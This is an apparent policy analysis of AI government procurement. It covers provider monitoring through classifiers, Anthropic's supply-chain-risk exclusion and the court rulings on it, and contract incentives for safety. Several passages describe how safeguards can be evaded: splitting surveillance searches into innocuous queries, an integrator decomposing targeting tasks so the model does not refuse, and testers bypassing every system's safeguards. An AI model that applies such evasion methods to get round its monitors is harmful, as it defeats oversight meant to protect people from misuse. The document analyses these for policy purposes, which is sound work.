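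Brundage and colleagues also recommend writing audit requirements into public procurement, with the strictest ones for fields such as health and defence. But an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks because developers frequently change their models and software. A clause requiring one audit a year would leave an agency with an out-of-date report most of the time. They propose that each finding expire when its assumptions no longer hold, and that a new review follow any major release or serious incident.

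Apollo Research, an AI evaluation group, wants evaluators to work inside AI developers for longer periods. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) lists specific claims these evaluators could check, such as the claim that a developer's monitors cover every internal use of its AI agents. Apollo has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. An agency could ask for such a project's findings as a contract deliverable, which would cost it much less than sending its own inspectors.

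### What a provider can see of a government's use

OpenAI's Pentagon agreement is the best-known attempt to check whether the customer keeps to the terms. OpenAI delivers its models only through the cloud, runs the safety stack itself, and keeps security-cleared engineers and safety researchers "in the loop". The stack includes classifiers, which are separate programs that sort requests or answers into categories and can flag or block them. OpenAI says this arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. Some of the arrangement did not exist when OpenAI made that promise. *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Fortune, 2026) reported that OpenAI "plans to build" the technical systems for enforcing the red lines.

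A classifier can assess only the data that passes through it. If an officer asked the model to choose targets from live video and send the coordinates to a drone, the request would probably reveal its purpose. Surveillance is much harder to recognise, because a table of phone numbers, places and times looks the same whether an analyst is following foreign smugglers or American protesters. The facts that distinguish the two cases may be in another database. An analyst could also divide a large search into many innocent-looking questions and combine the answers in a spreadsheet. When the model proposes a target, the classifier cannot detect whether anyone considers the proposal before firing.

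False alarms are also a problem when violations are rare. Suppose military staff send a million requests a day and ten break the rules. A classifier that catches 99% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of permitted requests would flag nearly all ten violations and about 1,000 permitted requests. If it blocks everything it flags, it interrupts lawful military work about 1,000 times a day. If it only flags requests, someone with a security clearance has to read about 100 of them for each real violation.

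Cleared staff can supply some of the context that a classifier lacks. However, a clearance does not entitle its holder to see every secret programme, so officials can still decide what OpenAI's staff learn. Those staff also could not describe a classified misuse in public. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions", according to Tillipman.

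Determined users can sometimes get past the safeguards altogether. In late 2025, the British government published *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which announced AISI's first report on trends in frontier AI. The time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, but they could still bypass the safeguards of every system they tested. Several hours is not much of an obstacle for a military unit with its own software engineers, though most officials would have little reason to attack a tool their employer had bought.

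### When the model runs on government systems

A provider loses most of this information when somebody else runs the model. Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it has no visibility into Claude, no technical means of controlling it and no kill switch once the Pentagon has deployed it, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) reports that Thiyagu Ramasamy, who leads Anthropic's public sector business, declared that its staff cannot log into a military system to change the model. Any update would need approval from the government and the cloud company that hosts the model, according to LLMBase's *Anthropic Claude Sabotage Claims Disputed in Court Filing* (2026).

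So Claude was running in a cloud too, and "cloud-only" delivery doesn't guarantee that a provider can monitor use of its model or update its safeguards. That depends on who operates the software around the model. OpenAI says it operates that software and can therefore watch for misuse and update its classifiers. Anthropic could do neither under the arrangement it described in court.

Refusals that a model learned in training still work on a government system, because they are part of the model. The D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) records that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from performing tasks that government users requested. But the developer of a model on such a system cannot see which requests the model accepts, and it cannot correct mistaken refusals. The government can look for unwelcome refusals in advance,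 since Anthropic says the Pentagon can test models before deploying them.

An integrator can weaken even trained refusals. For example, Palantir's software might break a targeting task into steps and ask the model only to rank 40 sets of coordinates by how closely they match a description. The model would have little reason to refuse, and the developer would have to ask Palantir what the ranking was for.

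### Remedies on each side

A government that catches a provider breaking the terms can usually respond at once by rejecting a deliverable, withholding payment, suspending the model or ending the contract. A provider's options are slower. Under ordinary federal contracts, disputes go through the Contract Disputes Act procedure. The contractor typically has to keep working in the meantime, and it usually receives money if it wins.

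Damages work well for an unpaid invoice, but they are much less useful when an agency has used the developer's model to profile 5,000 Americans. The developer may have lost no income, and the people profiled have no contract to enforce. A term that only repeats the law can still help a little, because it can give the developer a claim it would not otherwise have. In the Washington Technology article, Tillipman explains that OpenAI generally could not sue over other people's Fourth Amendment rights, but it could claim that the same conduct broke its own agreement.

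Under an other transaction agreement, the parties can copy the Contract Disputes Act procedure, write a faster one or include none. A well-advised provider could negotiate a procedure that produces a decision within days, which ordinary contracts rarely offer, but a provider that signed in a hurry might have no procedure. Altman has admitted that OpenAI's deal, which the two sides negotiated over a few days, was "rushed".

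OpenAI's published response to a violation is to terminate the contract. That would come too late to prevent the misuse and might not stop further use. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had come to depend on Claude so heavily that, if Anthropic told the military to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep the technology until it had a replacement.

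Tillipman concludes that contracts are hard to enforce against a government. OpenAI replies that it doesn't rely on contract remedies alone, because its safety stack can block a forbidden use as someone attempts it. Tillipman largely agrees, writing that technical enforcement may achieve what contract terms cannot and may be the most meaningful protection in the deal. But she questions what happens when the safeguard conflicts with the "any lawful use" term.

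### When a classifier blocks a lawful use

Suppose a military analyst uploads a year of location records that the Pentagon bought from a data broker, covering 40,000 phones. The analyst asks OpenAI's model to find every phone that visited a foreign arms dealer's office and trace where else it went. A classifier detects that some of the phones are in Ohio most nights and blocks the request. Government lawyers consider the search lawful foreign intelligence work and any Americans in the results incidental. OpenAI considers it deliberate tracking of Americans, which its contract prohibits.

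Without the classifier, Tillipman's criticism would apply in full, because the analyst would have the results within minutes and OpenAI might never hear about them. The classifier has stopped the search, so the government has to persuade OpenAI or start a dispute. Delay normally favours the government, but here it favours the company. This advantage of technical safeguards over promises lasts only if the contract allows the block to remain while the two sides argue.

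The published wording could support either side. It allows all lawful purposes, but it also requires any use to be consistent with operational requirements and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". OpenAI could argue that its classifiers are among those protocols. The Pentagon could reply that a new classifier is not "well-established", and that its operational requirements include the search. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over the safety stack, but that phrase comes from its commentary on the deal, not from the contract language it published.

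Tillipman identifies several undisclosed terms that would settle the question.

| Undisclosed term | The block stands if... | The search goes ahead if... |
|---|---|---|
| Priority between the provisions | The safety stack limits the "all lawful purposes" term | The "all lawful purposes" term prevails over the safety stack |
| Right to override | Only OpenAI may change a classifier | The government may order OpenAI to adjust or bypass it |
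| Notice and cure (the warning due before a penalty, and the time allowed to fix the problem) | OpenAI has weeks to respond to a complaint | OpenAI must restore a lawful use within hours |
| Dispute resolution | The block remains until a neutral person decides | The government's view applies until then |
| Version of the law | The contract freezes an older rule that prohibits the search | The contract follows a newer rule that permits it |

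The right to override matters most. If the government has it, the search will probably go ahead regardless of the other terms, and OpenAI will have only the slow remedies that Tillipman describes. If the government lacks it, OpenAI can keep the block in place, although the contract might still let the Pentagon treat the refusal as a failure to deliver and withhold payment. Google's reported agreement to adjust its filters on request comes close to an override right. NSPM-11 directs agencies to make sure that no company can prevent the use of AI they depend on, so officials have a strong reason to demand an override in any new or amended agreement.

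The government can also act outside the contract by excluding a vendor as a supply-chain risk. The appeals court that upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic held that training restrictions into Claude counted as "manipulating" the product under a law on supply-chain risks, whatever the company's motive (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear losing functions that it "deems contractually authorized and necessary" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) had argued on the government's side that a vendor's ability to withhold or alter access is an operational risk even if the vendor means no harm.

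By that reasoning, a classifier that OpenAI can update overnight could also be a supply-chain risk. It arguably gives OpenAI more control during an operation than Anthropic had, since Anthropic could not change a deployed model on its own. The Pentagon is much less likely to exclude OpenAI, which accepted the contract term that Anthropic refused. But even if every term in the table favoured OpenAI, its lawyers would have to consider the risk of exclusion before deciding to keep the block.

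Altman seems to see the safety stack as something the government puts up with. He told employees he hoped that good models would keep officials willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer the government whatever it wanted. In that case the analyst could run the 40,000 phone records through another company's model, and OpenAI's classifier would not protect anyone in Ohio.

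## What happens when a supplier refuses the terms?

A supplier that refuses a contract term normally loses only the contract. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's "any lawful use" term in February 2026, the government also tried to stop other companies from using Anthropic's products. Two federal courts have since reviewed the government's actions and reached opposite results under two similar statutes.

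### From ultimatum to exclusion

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the dispute, including Judge Rita Lin's summary of the undisputed facts. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions before Claude could be added to GenAI.mil. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

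On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". He said that if the company refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar other agencies and anyone affiliated with the department from working with it. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is essential. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

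On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". GSA suspended Claude on its shared AI platform that day, and the Treasury and other agencies followed within a week.

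The formal paperwork came afterwards. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, finished a four-page risk memorandum on March 2, and Hegseth signed determinations under two separate statutes on March 3. Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." By March 6 the department had ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

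Anthropic sued in California and in Washington on March 9. On March 26, Lin blocked the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and one of the designations. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to pause the other designation. Its judges thought the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company mattered less than the danger of having a court manage the military's AI supply during a war. That designation has therefore been in force since March, while the broader measures lasted about four weeks.

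### Declining to buy and barring a supplier

Anthropic never claimed a right to the Pentagon's business. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers, and Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". At the appeal hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that a government dissatisfied with a model could choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

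The difference between declining to buy from a supplier and barring it is clearest from another company's position. Suppose a software firm earns $10 million a year from a Pentagon logistics contract and $90 million from hospitals, and uses Claude in both products.

| Government action | Effect on the logistics product | Effect on the hospital product |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon stops buying from Anthropic | None | None |
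| The Pentagon excludes Anthropic from its supply chain | The firm must remove Claude | None |
| Hegseth's announcement of February 27 | The firm must remove Claude | The firm must remove Claude or give up its Pentagon work |

The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised the ban in the last row. They also told Lin that the designation before her would not stop contractors from using Claude in commercial work or work for other agencies, the law firm Wiley reports in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

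Even the narrower exclusion can affect work that has little to do with the military. It applies to contractors through a FAR clause that bans covered products "as part of the performance of the contract". National Law Review asks whether the ban extends to a human resources tool that runs on Claude and indirectly supports a Pentagon project. Some contractors may remove Anthropic's products altogether, because that is easier than proving which uses the clause allows. The logistics firm might do the same if one team of engineers maintained both of its products.

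The Pentagon had a reason to do more than decline to buy. Much of its use of Claude came through Palantir and other contractors, so ending its own agreement with Anthropic would have left Claude in their products. However, the Pentagon could have told contractors not to use Claude in particular military projects. According to Wiley, the Justice Department acknowledged that the Pentagon could give such instructions separately from the designation.

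### Two statutes with different definitions

Two statutes let officials exclude a technology supplier as a "supply chain risk". The older one, section 3252 of Title 10, comes from the defence authorisation act for 2011, when Congress was worried about attacks on military computer systems. Section 4713 of Title 41 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, or FASCSA.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 (FASCSA) |
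|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Which court heard the case | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, which has exclusive jurisdiction |
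| Result | Set aside on August 27 | Upheld on September 25, by two votes to one |

Lin concluded that section 3252 is about covert acts such as hacking. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and negotiated over them for months. In her view, a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on a contract term.

She also found that the government's explanation had changed. Michael's memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it could not reach a deployed model, the government argued instead that the company might hide something harmful in a future version. Lin replied that many defence technology suppliers could attempt the same thing, and that the Pentagon tests each new Claude model before approving it.

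The Pentagon had also skipped important steps. Section 3252 requires the secretary to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical letters to congressional committees, and none discussed any alternative. The department's rules call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. It came instead from Michael, who ran research and engineering and was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He completed it one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Lin concluded that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext.

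### The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate"

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. He argued that the words "any person" cover a supplier that is nobody's adversary. In his view, Anthropic manipulates Claude's design, in the ordinary sense of the word, by deliberately training it to refuse certain tasks, and those refusals deny users a function. He concluded that Anthropic's conduct meets the definition whatever its motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

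Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions". He called the manipulation a "certainty" rather than a risk, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic cannot reach a model once it is deployed, but this did not change the result, because the company trains every new version and the military cannot keep using old models forever.

FASCSA also requires the secretary to find that less intrusive measures are "not reasonably available". The majority accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" to avoid the delay and expense of examining every contractor's use of Claude. It excused the lack of advance notice because Anthropic had later received the government's evidence, responded to it and lost. Katsas said he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute, so a supplier can be a supply-chain risk under one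 law but not the other.

The statute's wording supports the majority. In 2018 Congress wrote "any person" where the older law said "an adversary", and a person can "extract data" from a product or "deny" its use without malice. But every software company deliberately shapes its product's design, so the wording could also cover ordinary vendors. National Law Review gives the example of an online service that can cut off a customer for not paying. Because the service can "deny" the government access, officials could call it a supply-chain risk. They would still have to find that excluding it was necessary for national security and that no milder measure was reasonably available. Those conditions should protect most ordinary vendors, but perhaps not one in a dispute with the secretary, because the majority let administrative convenience count heavily against milder measures.

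Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She relied on a common rule of interpretation, under which a general phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the specific words before it. Since "otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she read it as covering only subversive and deceptive acts, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

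Her reading gives the statute a sensible limit that the majority's reading lacks. But under her reading, if a supplier openly built in a restriction that endangered a mission, officials could not use FASCSA to remove its product from other contractors' systems. They would have to use ordinary contract terms, which are available but slower.

### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

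The court does not appear to have decided by early December whether to rehear the case as a full court. Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks this one is likely, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch. In the meantime, contractors have to treat the exclusion as binding. Anthropic's victory in California doesn't help them much, because the government "only had to win once" (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

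### Conditions on public money and punishment for speech

Anthropic also argued in both courts that the government had punished it for its public statements, which the First Amendment protects.

In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the commissioners of a Kansas county had ended a rubbish hauler's contract after he criticised them. The Supreme Court held that the government may not end a contract to punish a contractor for speaking on matters of public concern, but that judges must weigh the speech against the government's legitimate interests as a buyer. The Court did not decide whether a new bidder with no existing government business has the same protection.

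Congress funded private groups to fight HIV/AIDS abroad on the condition that they adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the US Supreme Court struck down that condition for American groups. The government may set conditions that define what its money pays for, but it may not use the money to control what recipients say outside the programme.

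An "any lawful use" term looks like the permitted kind of condition, because it describes the service the Pentagon wants to buy. If the Pentagon required a supplier to stop publishing essays about autonomous weapons, it would be trying to control speech outside the contract. A demand that a developer remove certain refusals from the models it sells to everyone would be harder to classify. The government could call the demand part of the service, but meeting it would also change what the developer offers the public.

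Even when the government is allowed to insist on a term, it can still act unlawfully if it uses a supplier's refusal as an excuse to punish speech. Suppose one AI company signs the term but criticises it in newspapers, and another refuses the term and says nothing. The Pentagon would probably be reacting to the speech if it excluded only the first company, and to the refusal if it excluded only the second. Anthropic refused and criticised at the same time, so judges had to work out from the documents what the Pentagon would have done if the company had refused quietly.

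Under the test that Lin applied, the supplier must first show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can then win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech, not merely that it could have.

Lin considered the government's own words strong evidence. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk grew when the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Anthropic had kept the same two restrictions for about two years, during which it received a Top Secret facility clearance and consistent praise. No mention of a supply-chain risk appeared in the record until the dispute became public. When Lin asked the government's lawyer whether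 it would be unconstitutional to end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

The D.C. Circuit majority found no causal link between Anthropic's speech and its exclusion. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without retaliation, and the Pentagon kept negotiating after the company published articles calling for limits. The exclusion came only after Anthropic refused a term the Pentagon considered essential.

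The February 24 meeting supports the majority, because Hegseth threatened the designation if Anthropic did not accept the term, two days before Amodei publicly refused. Anthropic's two years without dispute under the same restrictions also prove less than Lin suggests, because the Pentagon had not yet demanded that it remove them. However, the government's claim to Lin's court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model, whatever rights the contract gave the Pentagon, counts against the majority. If that was the real concern, accepting the term would not have removed it.

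The two findings are easier to reconcile because the courts reviewed different measures. The D.C. Circuit considered only the exclusion under FASCSA, which is at least related to the contract dispute. Lin also considered a permanent government-wide ban and a boycott covering companies' private business. A refusal to accept a military contract term does not explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, or why a defence contractor could not use it for hospital software. Lin's finding of retaliation is most convincing for these broader measures. It is much less clear which reason mattered more for the FASCSA exclusion alone.

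Even AFPI, which supports the government, says a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a supplier can still do both, but if it declines one term, it may now lose the business of other contractors as well.

### Will suppliers stop objecting?

Henderson's warning depends on how exclusion changes the cost of refusing a term. Suppose a developer expects $100 million in profit from a Pentagon contract and another $1 billion from selling to companies that also work for the Pentagon. If it loses only the contract, refusing costs $100 million. If refusing also carries a 20% chance of losing half the other profit, the expected cost doubles to $200 million. The government could make other companies more cautious by excluding only a few. NSPM-11's rule on ending contracts adds to the risk for a company that objects repeatedly.

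Lin's record shows that customers took the threat seriously. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the government's actions. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has no military role. Anthropic estimated that all the measures together would cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and billions of dollars in 2026. In a brief supporting Anthropic, the Industry Trade Associations (2026) described terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and said their members feared similar treatment.

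Most of this evidence comes from parties that wanted Anthropic to win, and much of it concerns the weeks before Lin's first injunction. It shows that exclusion frightens customers, but not that any developer has dropped an objection because of it.

The later AI contracts don't settle whether the exclusion made suppliers more timid. Google's reported terms from April are weaker than the ones OpenAI published in February and March, as one would expect if it had. But Hegseth told Anthropic on February 24, before anyone had been excluded, that he had many other vendors who had never raised its concerns. Those companies may simply have wanted the work or agreed with the Pentagon. OpenAI also obtained its added wording on surveillance three days after Hegseth announced the exclusion, so a supplier that had accepted the main term could still negotiate.

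Suppliers have also continued to object as a group. They sent GSA dozens of critical comments on its draft AI clause in the summer, and GSA changed much of it. TechNet and three other technology associations filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, and so did employees of OpenAI and Google in their personal capacities. One of those associations, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), later criticised the ruling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). An association can complain without putting any one member's contract at risk. Companies will therefore most likely object through trade groups, or in private before the military starts to depend on their products, and will less often refuse a term alone and in public. That would make it harder for outsiders to learn which safeguards the government had asked a developer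 to give up.

Anthropic kept both exceptions and went public on November 19 at a value of almost $2 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A very large developer can evidently survive the FASCSA exclusion. Nobody knows how Anthropic would have fared under the wider boycott, which Lin blocked within a month. A smaller company might not have lasted long enough to win in court.

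### How strong is the case for dependable tools?

The Pentagon can point to actual incidents. The D.C. Circuit relied on occasions when Claude refused government users' requests and on a dispute over Claude's use in an overseas operation. Media reports in the record identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. An Anthropic executive had questioned that use in a conversation with a contractor, and Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working.

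Both incidents look less serious in Lin's account. The refusals she describes happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, not the version built for national security. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Nothing in the record shows that Anthropic tried to stop the use of its model in the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the exclusion that the company had no objection.

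A commander could still reasonably worry about whether the next model will be dependable. Testing before deployment helps, but it may miss rare refusals for the same reason it misses rare leaks. An "any lawful use" term would not solve this problem, because a model can refuse by mistake even if its developer has agreed to the term. The government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" AI model. Concern about dependability is therefore a better reason to test every supplier's models and keep a second one ready than to exclude one supplier.

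The government's conduct also suggests that it trusted Anthropic more than it admitted. Freedom Bunker cites a CNBC report that the military used Claude in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a model especially good at finding security flaws, and the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it, according to news reports in Lin's record. This conduct is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. It is more consistent with the narrower complaint that Anthropic would not allow certain uses, since finding software flaws is not one of them.

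Michael made that narrower complaint on CNBC on November 20. He said Anthropic's terms prohibit "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, so defence companies cannot rely on its products. But RedState's account of the case lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic permits. Michael may have been thinking of the company's stricter commercial policy, which could apply to a weapons maker that buys Claude as an ordinary customer. If so, Anthropic and the Pentagon could settle part of the dispute by extending the military terms to defence contractors, though they would still disagree about the two exceptions.

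## Do contract terms change how developers handle safety?

The dispute with Anthropic was mostly about what the government could do with a finished model. Governments might also use contracts to change how developers build models, and some scholars think they should. Contract duties in other industries have sometimes changed how suppliers work for all their customers, but nearly all the publicly known changes in AI affect only the system that one customer receives.

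### Terms for one system and terms for the whole developer

A developer can meet the benefits agency's terms on accuracy, medical records and human review without changing its other products. Terms that affected its wider safety practice would look more like the following.

| Area of safety practice | A term that would change it | What the agency would need to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Test every new model for dangerous abilities during training, and pause if it passes an agreed threshold | Test results from inside the company |
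| Security | Protect the weights of all frontier models from theft, including unreleased ones | Inspections of the developer's networks |
| Release | Release no new model to anyone until outside testers have finished | Access to the model before release |
| Internal use | Monitor the AI agents that the developer's own researchers use | Records of internal use |

Contract terms that govern how developers handle safety are rare, partly because an agency usually buys a model after its developer has made the safety decisions. The agency could write terms about the next model, but it would be bargaining over a product it might never use.

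US procurement law also limits agencies to requirements that restrict competition only as far as their needs justify. The benefits agency can easily explain why it needs accurate answers, but it would have more trouble explaining why a developer must monitor research agents that never handle a claim, and a company that lost the contract could challenge that requirement. The military could make a better case for requiring strong protection of model weights, because an enemy that stole them could look for weaknesses in a system that soldiers rely on.

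Cost may matter most in whether a contract changes how a developer handles safety. A developer can add a filter for one customer cheaply, but a change to its release process affects its whole business. If waiting a month for outside testers would cost a developer $300 million in sales, it would not wait for the sake of a $20 million contract, however much the agency wants the tests.

### Why contractors cut what the contract leaves out

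Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, explain why a contractor may reduce quality without breaking its contract. In their model, the government and a contractor agree on a price for a basic service. The contractor can then look for ways to cut costs, which usually also lower quality, or ways to improve quality. Both sides can see the results, but neither could prove them in court, so the contract cannot reward or forbid them.

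The contractor controls its own operations, so it can cut costs without permission and keep the whole saving. Suppose an AI provider spends $1.5 million of staff time finding a way to shorten its safety tests. The shorter tests save it $3 million but make the service worth $2 million less to the agency. The provider gains $1.5 million, but the provider and the agency together lose $500,000.

Improvements have the opposite problem, because the provider has to persuade the agency to pay extra for them. Hart and colleagues assume the two sides split the gain equally. If better monitoring would be worth $3 million and cost $2 million to develop, the provider would receive only $1.5 million, so it would not do the work.

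In the model's notation, effort *e* on cutting costs saves *c*(*e*) and causes damage *b*(*e*), while effort *i* on improvement adds *β*(*i*). The two sides' combined benefit is greatest when *c*′(*e*) − *b*′(*e*) = 1 and *β*′(*i*) = 1. The contractor instead chooses *c*′(*e*) = 1 and ½*β*′(*i*) = 1, so it cuts too much and improves too little. Government employees would need permission for either kind of change, and Hart and colleagues expect them to do too little of both. Private provision is therefore always cheaper in the model, but its quality may be higher or lower.

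Prisons were their main example. Private prisons in the United States cost perhaps 10% less than public ones, largely because they paid guards less. Prison contracts could be very detailed. A contract could adopt the American Correctional Association's 463 standards for adult prisons, but most of these required a written policy without specifying its contents.

In Tennessee, a private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff over 15 months, compared with 21 and 51 at two public prisons. The state still rated all three highly and thought the prisons might have recorded injuries differently. At a privately run immigration detention centre in New Jersey, the contractor hired people who had previously guarded goods in warehouses, which the contract allowed. It also gave guards less training than the contract required. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called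 the police from a pay phone. Hart and colleagues acknowledge that these are only a few cases and that nobody had systematic evidence on quality.

An AI contract that requires a developer to have a safety policy could fail in the same way as the prison standards, because a weak policy would satisfy it.

Hart and colleagues are more optimistic about weapons. They argue that the government can protect quality by requiring weapons to meet clear performance tests, and that private firms have strong reasons to innovate. Governments also want innovation in AI, but performance tests give much less protection against rare failures.

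The model also assumes that the contractor has no other customers. AI developers have many, and competition would discourage them from cutting safety if customers could judge it. Hart and colleagues think customers can plausibly judge schools but probably cannot judge health care. AI safety seems closer to health care, since customers cannot easily judge it. An unsafe AI system might also harm people who are not customers.

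### How paying for one task can reduce another

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study a worker or contractor who has several tasks and limited attention. They give the example of paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics fear that teachers will then spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure.

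The same thing could happen when an AI provider divides its effort between capability and safety. Let *x* be its capability effort and *s* its safety effort, and suppose it chooses them to maximise

*ax* + 4√*s* − (*x* + *s*)²/2

The government pays *a* for each unit of capability. The term 4√*s* represents the provider's own reasons to care about safety, such as its reputation and its staff's values. The last term is the cost of effort, which rises faster as the provider does more work on capability or safety, because both use the same engineers and computers.

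The provider adds capability effort until another unit costs as much as it earns, so *a* = *x* + *s*. It adds safety effort until the benefit of another unit equals that cost, so 2/√*s* = *x* + *s*. Therefore 2/√*s* = *a*, which gives *s* = 4/*a*² for any *a* of 2 or more.

| Payment for capability (*a*) | Payment for safety (*b*) | Capability effort (*x*) | Safety effort (*s*) |
|---|---|---|---|
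| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 3.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Doubling the payment for capability cuts safety effort by three quarters, although the provider cares about safety as much as before. The agency can restore safety effort to 1 by also paying 2 for each unit of safety, but only if it can measure safety. If it pays for a poor proxy, such as the length of a test report, the provider will write longer reports without necessarily putting more effort into safety.

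Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that a buyer can also encourage a task by paying less for the tasks that compete with it. Suppose a unit of capability is worth 3 to the government and a unit of safety is worth 2, but the government can measure only capability. If it pays the full 3 per unit of capability, safety effort falls to about 0.44. Paying 2 gives the two sides the largest combined gain, 7 rather than about 6.7, because the extra safety is worth more than the lost capability. In some cases the best contract has no performance payment. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this may explain why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and annoying. The builder might hurry and neglect details that the owner cannot easily measure.

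These results depend on the two tasks competing for the same resources. If the provider had separate staff and computers for safety, with costs of *x*²/2 and *s*²/2, safety effort would stay at about 1.59 whatever the government paid for capability. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly recommend giving easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another. A contract that reserves staff and computing for safety might therefore do more for safety than one that pays a small safety bonus.

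Capability and safety can also support each other. A model that follows instructions more reliably is more useful and less likely to reveal a claimant's records after the agency has told it not to. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, when two tasks help each other, paying for the measured one increases effort on both. But the problem is most serious for safety work that competes directly with a product launch, such as several more weeks of testing. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy rewards fast deployment and heavy use, so it strengthens the incentive to improve capability without a similar incentive for safety.

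### What happens when providers learn the measure

US job training programmes show how quickly providers can adapt to a measure. Under a 1982 law, more than 620 local training centres received small budget increases if they beat their performance targets. The most important measure was the share of trainees who had a job on the day the centre closed their files, which it could do up to 90 days after training ended.

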